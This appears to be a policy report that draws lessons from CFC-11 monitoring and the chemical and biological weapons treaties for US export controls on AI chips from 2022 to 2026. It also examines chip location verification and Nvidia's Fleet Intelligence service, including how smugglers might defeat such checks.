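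In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended worldwide in 2010. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded nothing unusual, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, CFC-11 levels jumped whenever polluted air passed over, and the jumps grew after 2012. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they located the source by using weather data to simulate how the gas would have travelled to the two stations.

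They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60% of the global increase. The most likely explanation was unreported new production, but air samples could not identify the industry responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the agency, a campaign group, had investigated on the ground the year before and found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers.

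Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories, and emissions fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, give or take 1,000, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure led to enforcement, though the measurements alone can't prove it.

The illegal emissions had lasted about five years before anyone reported them. Detecting them also depended partly on luck, because the two stations happened to be downwind of the source. The researchers wrote in The Conversation (2019) that the episode had revealed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions, and between 40 and 60% of the global increase still had no identified source. Governments were still discussing gaps in the monitoring network in 2024.

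### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

Under the CWC's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks may store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. Because this definition does not depend on a list, it also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

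Inspectors can't visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that guide declarations and inspections. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as weapons and the ingredients for the last stage of making them. Its rules are especially strict, according to Costanzi Research, the chemist Stefano Costanzi's group. A chemical outside the schedules can still be an illegal weapon, but routine checks are much less likely to find it.

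The schedules stayed the same for more than 20 years. For much of that time, there were published claims that Soviet scientists had developed a more toxic group of nerve agents, the Novichoks. The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's checks, considered the claims in 2011 but had no way to confirm them, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). In March 2018, someone used a Novichok against a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A second exposure that June, in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman.

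The convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules. A state proposes a change, the head of the OPCW evaluates it, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation. The change is approved unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference of member states decides. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and the Council recommended this in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days, so the proposal went to the conference, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. The conference adopted it in November 2019, along with most of a rival Russian proposal, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The process took 20 months, and no national parliament had to ratify the result.

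The two proposals described the new chemicals very differently. The joint proposal defined each family by a fixed core with four positions where a chemist could attach different groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle shows how large these families are. There are 879 possible carbon groups, excluding those with rings. Two of the positions can hold any of these groups or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two positions are interchangeable, so together they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations.

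880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion structures

Russia's proposal for the same families allowed only one or two carbon atoms at each position and covered seven structures. Russia complained that the broad proposal would include chemicals of low toxicity, while some academic chemists worried that neither proposal covered enough.

The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, about two months after the changes took effect, supported the chemists' view. The agent combined features of two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. It was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so nobody needed to amend the convention to call the attack a violation.

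But the broad definition didn't lead to an investigation in Russia. An OPCW team was ready to go there but never did. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally put questions to Russia, which sent back a long set of documents without answering them. By the time Kelle wrote, no state had requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, and he doubted that such an inspection could establish who was responsible.

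Even a good definition is hard to apply at a border. Kelle points out that a chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family, but most enforcement officials are not chemists and prefer a plain list of names. The OPCW therefore had more to do after the vote. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what governments now had to declare, and laboratories checked reference data so that analysts could recognise the new agents in a sample.

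### What industry accepted and what it refused

Chemical companies had reason to fear that inspectors looking for weapons might see trade secrets. The American industry responded by helping to write the rules. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) describes the result, called managed access. Inspectors and the host government negotiate what the inspectors may see and do inside a plant. The government can protect confidential information, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. The industry also held trial inspections, and its trade association later shared the lessons with experts on biological weapons (CSIS, 2004).

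Negotiators borrowed much of this for the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 they worked on a protocol that would require countries to declare the most relevant facilities, let inspectors visit some of them at random, and provide for investigations of suspected violations. Klotz and colleagues, a group drawn from the American drug industry's association, PhRMA, and the Federation of American Scientists, report that both organisations supported declarations, investigations and managed access. PhRMA rejected the random visits, which in its view put confidential information and a company's reputation at risk for too little benefit. A single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment. PhRMA also wanted a three-quarters majority of the protocol's governing body to approve any investigation before it began (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*).

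In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol and said that no changes could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasoning of Donald Mahley, the American negotiator. Chemical weapons need ingredients that only a limited number of plants make, and those plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Governments could declare all such plants, and any undeclared one would be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could make biological weapons. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said the number kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample of them, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He also feared that the protocol would put trade secrets and American biodefence research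 at risk.

Mahley denied that drug companies had decided the matter (USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). The companies did have allies in the Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, which had wanted weaker inspections for years, partly to protect military secrets. Tucker reports that disagreement within the government kept the United States from taking a leading role in the talks until 1998.

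Other countries also made agreement difficult. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Russia wanted to define the banned agents exactly and to presume that any facility holding less than a set quantity was innocent. Ward calls such limits "safe harbors" for a weapons programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led an effort to override national export controls, and many developing countries wanted binding promises of aid. Every participant had to consent, so any of these disputes could have blocked the protocol.

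Shortly before the American announcement, about fifty countries supported finishing the talks, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, though some diplomats suspected that others backed the draft only because they expected the United States to block it. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a huge mistake. Tucker (2005), in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, reports that Jez Littlewood, who wrote an insider's history of the talks, considers the United States the main cause of the failure but spreads the blame widely. The drug industry's resistance clearly contributed, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause.

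### A broad rule for chips with a shorter list

A chip regime could copy the CWC by separating what it forbids from what it inspects. The general rule would forbid anyone to assemble more than a set amount of computing power without permission, whatever the hardware. A narrower list would name the kinds of chip that makers must report and inspectors must track. A new accelerator would fall under the rule from its first sale, even if officials took a year to list it. Current American rules don't work this way, because their licence requirements apply to particular categories of the control list.

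The general rule could not depend on purpose as the CWC does. Drinking water and artillery shells are easy to tell apart, but a chip does the same multiplications for a permitted AI model as for a forbidden one. The rule would have to use an amount instead, which creates the problem that Ward saw in the Russian proposals, because a cheat would know how much hardware is safe to hold. A chip regime can hardly do without a threshold because there are millions of ordinary computers, but it could start routine inspections at the threshold and still allow inspectors to investigate a suspicious collection of chips below it.

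Like the broad Novichok entries, TPP, the American measure of a chip's speed, covers chips that nobody has yet designed. It is also easier to apply than a chemical family, because an official can calculate it from a data sheet. But a chip designer who knows the formula can aim just below the limit, so the regime would need a quick way to revise it. The CWC's 20 months were fast for a treaty but would be slow for computing, as the frequent changes to the supercomputer threshold suggest.

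Mahley's comparison between chemical and biological sites is probably the most useful test for a new class of hardware. Large data centres resemble chemical plants because they are limited in number, they need special equipment, and an undeclared one would raise questions. A few hundred graphics cards in an office are more like a biology laboratory. A regime that required every such site to be declared and visited would run into the problem Mahley described, even if every company cooperated.

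The CFC case is less encouraging about substitutes, because switching from CFCs to HCFCs served the treaty's purpose, whereas a buyer who switches from a controlled chip to an uncontrolled one that trains the same model has escaped the regime. DuPont could also profit from the replacement, while Nvidia may lose the sale to a competitor. A chipmaker therefore has reason to resist rules that apply only to its own products and to prefer rules that also cover its competitors, much as DuPont objected to unilateral regulation.

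### Whether chips have an equivalent of air sampling

Atmospheric measurement works for CFC-11 because the gas leaks, lasts for decades, travels across borders and has no natural source. Chips emit nothing as distinctive. Their electricity use and heat may reveal a large data centre from outside, but many other machines also use electricity and produce heat, so neither signal identifies the chips.

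Inspectors could instead compare totals. If memory makers supplied enough high-bandwidth memory for a million accelerators and governments declared only 800,000, someone would have to explain the other 200,000. This is closer to the protocol's comparison of production and trade reports than to air sampling, because the figures would come from companies and governments that might have reason to misreport them.

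Even a perfect equivalent of air sampling for hidden chips might be too slow. The illegal CFC-11 did limited harm in the five years before scientists reported it, because the ozone layer recovers over decades and a few thousand extra tonnes a year only delay that recovery. A developer with hidden chips could finish training a model in months. Air sampling also traced the emissions only to provinces, so investigators had to find the factories on the ground. A remote signal of hidden chips would likewise be of little use unless inspectors had the right to visit suspected sites.

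## How United States export rules took in new AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022. By the end of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed the definition of a controlled chip or the licensing terms at least five times, often because Nvidia or its customers had found a lawful way around the previous version. Unlike the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, which loosened as hardware improved, the AI chip rules mostly widened until January 2026, when the government opened a limited route for sales to China.

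### The 2022 definition and the chips designed around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by adding two entries to its control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. It would review most licence applications for China under a presumption of denial.

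A chip fell under 3A090 only if it had a speed score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. BIS had set these limits at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then the company's main data-centre GPU, which scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Including link speed made sense because chips that train a model together constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave them idle.

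But the rules covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by slowing the links between chips and keeping the arithmetic speed. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had still been able to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

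### Performance density and consumer cards

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control without naming them. It also added the performance density measure, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The new definition had two clauses and an exemption:

- 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92.
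- 3A090.b covers weaker chips. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 falls under it if its density is between 1.6 and 5.92. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under it if its density is between 3.2 and 5.92.
- Neither clause applies to a chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres, unless the chip's TPP is at least 4,800.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of less powerful chips that an exporter could ship after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), though BIS might restrict them later. Notification let officials learn early about products just under the main limit. In April 2024 BIS removed the notification requirement for some destinations but kept it for exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries.

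The exemption covered nearly all gaming cards, except Nvidia's fastest, the RTX 4090, whose score exceeded 4,800. Nvidia responded at the end of December 2023 with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

### Three chips measured

The table applies the 2023 definition to three Nvidia products, using Nvidia's specifications. The speeds are for dense calculations, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's data sheets often lead with a figure twice as high, which a chip can reach only on sparse data, where it skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts the dense figure. TPP here is 16 times the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers.

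| | H100 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 330 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 5,280 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 609 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 1,008 |
| Clause that covers it | 3A090.a | None | 3A090.a |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its total processing performance is 32 points below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b would cover it, and its performance density is just under the 3.2 in the other half of that clause. The H20 uses the same die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic switched off. Density is performance divided by the area of the whole die, including idle circuits, so switching off circuits lowers both figures. The density measure was meant to catch small, efficient chips, so the H20 passes because it is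 large and inefficient. The drawback for Nvidia is that each H20 takes up as much of a wafer as an H100.

The RTX 4090's score overstates its training performance because BIS uses the highest value a chip can reach. The chip performs 330 trillion operations per second when it keeps its running totals in 16 bits, but only half as many with the more precise 32-bit totals that training usually needs.

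### Memory bandwidth and the H20

The formulas' omission of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory, matters most when a trained model writes text. The model produces one small piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read nearly all the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so the upper limit for one user is:

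H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 pieces per second
H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 pieces per second

By this measure the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15% as high. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it then does more arithmetic each time it reads its memory. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, and BIS's definition covered only performance in training.

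In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as 3A090.c. The control took effect on 2 December, with some compliance delayed until the end of the month, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). It applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included every HBM stack then in production.

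This control on HBM as a component was aimed at Chinese companies that design their own accelerators and need HBM for them. It does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. A Chinese buyer could no longer import HBM stacks alone without a licence, but could still import H20s with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached.

On 9 April 2025 BIS informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Memory and link speed were therefore criteria again, but only in a letter to one company, and the published definition did not change. In July Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences.

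### A ceiling for sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The definition of a controlled chip did not change, and both chips still need a licence. But BIS now reviews applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case, instead of presuming denial.

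The ceiling includes memory bandwidth, which is not part of the definition. BIS again set the limits to fit existing products. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it falls just under the ceiling. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it, with a TPP of about 36,000. The H200 has roughly the same TPP as the H100, which is more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia had needed special permission to export the H20 nine months earlier.

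Two conditions make it harder for companies to design chips to fit this ceiling. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes chips developed later. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

An independent laboratory then has to confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample that it picks from the batch. The earlier rules provided no such evidence, since officials relied on makers' data sheets. The tests can show that a chip is as slow as its maker claims, but not where it goes or what it does after delivery.

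The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. This condition protects American supply, as does the cap on shipments to China at half of shipments to American customers. Neither sets a fixed limit on how much computing power China can acquire, because the cap rises with American sales.

### Controlling use instead of shipment

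Chinese companies could meanwhile rent the computing power of chips they were not allowed to buy. In October 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS did not expressly say whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

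The Commerce Department addressed rented computing power in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and effective on publication three days later. The rule sets a licence threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and counts only the capacity that Chinese and other restricted companies can use, so a huge data centre that rents them a small part of its capacity can stay below it. Linked data centres that share work count as one system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one service among several buildings.

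The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. BIS has authority over goods, software and technology, so it treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip stays where it is. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. A supplier also needs a licence if the data centre will train models that are then provided to a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

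WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule, an abandoned scheme from January 2025, would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. But 12,000,000 is still enough for substantial training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3. On 750 such chips, roughly the number that fits under the threshold, the same run would take:

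2,800,000 ÷ (750 × 24) ≈ 156 days

So a restricted company could repeat that work in about five months without anyone needing a licence. But the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold is a real obstacle to training them.

The rule has the same weakness in its chip definition, because it covers only items listed under 3A090 (except HBM) and 4A090. Chips that score below the thresholds in both clauses, such as the H20, therefore do not appear to count towards the 12,000,000, however many a data centre rents out.

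BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it such powers, and that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now maintains that some of this renting was already illegal, for instance where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A court that disagreed could strike down the part of the regime that covers use.

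### How long each gap lasted

Chinese buyers could lawfully obtain the A800 for about a year before the 2023 revision covered it, and the H800 for about eight months. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, 13 months before the revision took effect. Chinese customers received the H20 for about a year before the April 2025 letter. Renting stayed lawful the longest, for the three years between the 2023 rule and the 2026 rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the end of loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

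A year is long compared with the few months it takes to train a model. Chips that a Chinese company imported during a gap also stay in China after BIS closes it, because an export control only affects later shipments. The November 2026 rule, by contrast, applies to chips already in foreign data centres. A late rule on use cannot undo computing that has already been done, but it can still stop further computing.

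### Who can change the list

Legal procedure caused very little of the delay. American export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect. BIS generally issues interim final rules, which apply at once and invite comments afterwards. Parts of the 2022 rule took effect on 7 October, six days before the Federal Register published them. BIS can act faster still by sending a letter to a single company, as it did for the H20. The November 2026 rule gives BIS a new power of this kind over shipments to data centres.

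Officials could have calculated the H20's scores as soon as they had its specifications. They needed the time to decide whether they objected to its export, and government departments disagreed about such questions. BIS said the November 2026 rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. In October 2023 the trade press expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). No statute required this, and the next change to the scope of the chip definition, the HBM clause, came nearly 14 months later.

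The same freedom lets an administration reverse a rule quickly. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. During the 18 months between the announcement and the removal, exporters had to work out from guidance which parts of the published rules BIS still enforced. In May 2026, for example, BIS (2026) had to restate that exporters needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated.

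International controls take longer to change than American ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's voluntary successor, has 42 members and changes its control lists by consensus, normally at one meeting a year. Each government then has to write the change into its own law. Russia is a member, so a control aimed at Russia's partners needs Russia's consent. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace its own chip control with a multilateral one if a relevant group adopted one, but in November 2026 the Bureau was still amending its own control.

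Allies have instead coordinated outside the group. In September 2024 the United States adopted controls on semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items that matched ones its partners had already introduced, as Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) reports. This approach avoids a veto, but countries that don't take part haven't agreed to the controls, which matters if one of them starts making accelerators.

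### Wide definitions and ordinary products

The chip industry objects that BIS keeps widening its rules to include products with no connection to national security. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) makes this objection to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped most countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The association complained that the rule covered both consumer and data-centre products, including older chips used in gaming, education and farming. It warned that customers would turn to foreign suppliers if American chips were hard to obtain. It also wanted BIS to verify whether comparable foreign products were available in sufficient quantity, a question that congressional auditors had pressed in the 1990s.

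The association's most concrete evidence was about the pace of change. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and those members expected it to double or triple again. If that growth reaches consumer cards, the fixed limit of 4,800 will soon cover ordinary ones. A card with half the RTX 4090's TPP would cross it by doubling its speed. The association has an interest in loose rules, but this part of its argument rests on arithmetic, and the supercomputer thresholds failed in the same way.

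Since 2022, each time BIS set a narrow limit, Nvidia had a product just below it within months. This broke no rule, and Nvidia had little reason to give up the Chinese market when the published limits allowed it to stay. But when a rule uses a narrow definition with an exact number, chipmakers can design their next chip to fall just outside it.

Since January 2025, BIS has taken a different approach at the factory, presuming that every logic chip made with advanced transistors is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption does not apply to chips from approved or authorised designers. In the original version of the rule, a packager could also rebut it by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 and 2029 for chips without HBM. A new kind of accelerator is therefore controlled from its first wafer,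 even if BIS has not heard of it. Raising the limit on a published schedule also avoids some of the improvisation of the 1990s.

The presumption burdens designers who have done nothing wrong. The association pointed out that a factory may not rely on an unapproved designer's specifications, so it cannot calculate the chip's TPP for the licence application. The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to escape. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's approval. A broad presumption is tolerable only if BIS has the staff to approve honest designers quickly.

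### Easier licences for chips with security features

Another proposal would reduce the burden by making licences easier to get, or unnecessary, for chips above the threshold that have specified security properties. BIS raised the possibility in its October 2023 rule, when it asked for ideas on technical features that would keep exported chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, responded with two designs. In one, each chip can communicate at full speed only with a fixed set of others, so a buyer can run models on a small group but can't build a large cluster. In the other, the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new digital licence.

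A rule based on whether a chip has a particular feature can cover any design, including new kinds of hardware. BIS would not need to know whether an accelerator was a GPU. Chipmakers would also gain a market by building the feature, and that incentive might work better than an order. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the mandatory features in the Chip Security Act, arguing that rushed and unproven ones could undermine trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). A voluntary scheme partly meets that objection, because a company that doubts the feature can apply for an ordinary licence.

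US export rules already make access to chips conditional on security, but the conditions apply to the buyer. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved data-centre operators would have received chips subject to conditions on access and security, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The January 2026 rule requires the Chinese recipient to describe its physical security and how it screens remote users. After the chips arrive, BIS has to trust the recipient about much of this, whereas a feature built into the chip would stay with it wherever it went.

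Someone still has to show that the feature can resist an owner with plenty of time and money, which is much harder than measuring speed, as the laboratory tests of January 2026 do. If the feature fails after 100,000 chips have been exported, BIS can't recall them. The incentive to add the feature also depends on ordinary licences being hard to get. Nvidia had less to gain from adding one once BIS began considering, case by case, sales to China of H200 chips with no special feature.

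## Location checks on Nvidia chips and their extension to other makers

Location verification by timed replies is the chip security feature closest to general use. BIS could use such a check because it now relies mostly on paperwork to learn where exported chips went. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user documents. In August 2025, Los Angeles prosecutors had charged two people over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over 5G mobile networks, investigators reconstructed the routes months or years later from shipping and payment records.

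### How a delay becomes a distance

The check works in four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends the signed number back. The owner can't prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
3. The server compares the signature with the maker's register of chips, which shows which chip replied.
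4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left:

10 ms ÷ 2 = 5 ms each way
5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. A stricter calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because an owner might send the signal by radio instead of fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

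An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip in China therefore can't pass for one in Singapore, though the reverse is possible. This makes a quick reply good evidence that a chip is not somewhere forbidden, while a slow one proves very little. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies the method to rented GPUs and calls the result an alibi. Its method draws a circle around each landmark and measures how far a candidate location falls outside any of the circles.

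How well these checks can show that a chip is outside China depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds can't be there, even if its signal travelled by radio. Much of Malaysia's data-centre industry is close enough to Singapore to pass easily. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would have to receive the chip's answer within about a millisecond to rule out that the chip is across the border, and computing the signature takes some of that time.

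Ordinary network traffic also takes detours, and routers often handle test signals last, so the circles are larger than they need to be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a statistical method that compares the delays with each landmark's past measurements and picks the most likely location. This can narrow the estimate, but an owner can distort it by adding delay on purpose. The cruder circle method is safer for export control because nobody can shrink a circle below the true distance.

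Researchers have long considered the approach practical. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found timing the most promising method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the approach as highly feasible on a timescale of two to four years, though with relatively low precision. Development has moved faster than that, since Avellar already reports a rudimentary working prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version.

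### Stolen keys and silent chips

The calculation depends on the key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracted it could put a copy in a cheap computer near the landmark, which would answer on time while the real chip worked in another country. Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In their small-scale tests, the method recognised up to 100% of the GPUs it had seen before. Those tests were too small to show whether it could tell hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips apart after years of wear, as a working system would have to.

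An owner could also attack the chip through its firmware, the built-in software. If the owner can reinstall an old version, any flaw that the maker has since fixed can be exploited again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but probably not enough, so secure checks might need new chips.

Even with a perfect key, the method only works on a chip that responds. A chip can't respond if it is switched off, in a warehouse, broken, behind a failed network link, or kept off the internet by its owner for security reasons. A smuggler can also block the server's signals. The server can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to ask the owner for an explanation and perhaps visit. If a landmark service covered 100,000 chips and 1% missed a check, inspectors would have to account for 1,000 chips.

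A chip's reply also shows only where it was at that moment. The Commerce Department admitted that its computer inspections in the 1990s had the same limit, but a server can repeat the location check every day at almost no cost. The check still doesn't show who is using the chip, so BIS needed separate rules on remote access.

Some diversion happens before there is a finished chip to check. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A location check on Nvidia's products could not have detected that. Preventing such diversion requires the manufacturer to know who its customer really is.

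### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's version of the location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a software service it introduced in late 2025 mainly as a tool for running data centres. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported at the time that Nvidia had demonstrated the location feature privately. The feature estimated a GPU's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

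The customer installs an open-source program on its own machines. The program reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see its equipment on a dashboard. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the data include power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, how heavily it uses its memory and links, and which software versions each server runs. The program can't switch off GPUs or change what they do. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

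Nvidia has since removed some of that choice. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud providers in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from providers that did not enrol. On 30 November the company said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. In the same announcement, which Martin (2026) quotes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their hardware in BIS audits, according to The Standard's *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint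 security executives to tighten chip oversight*.

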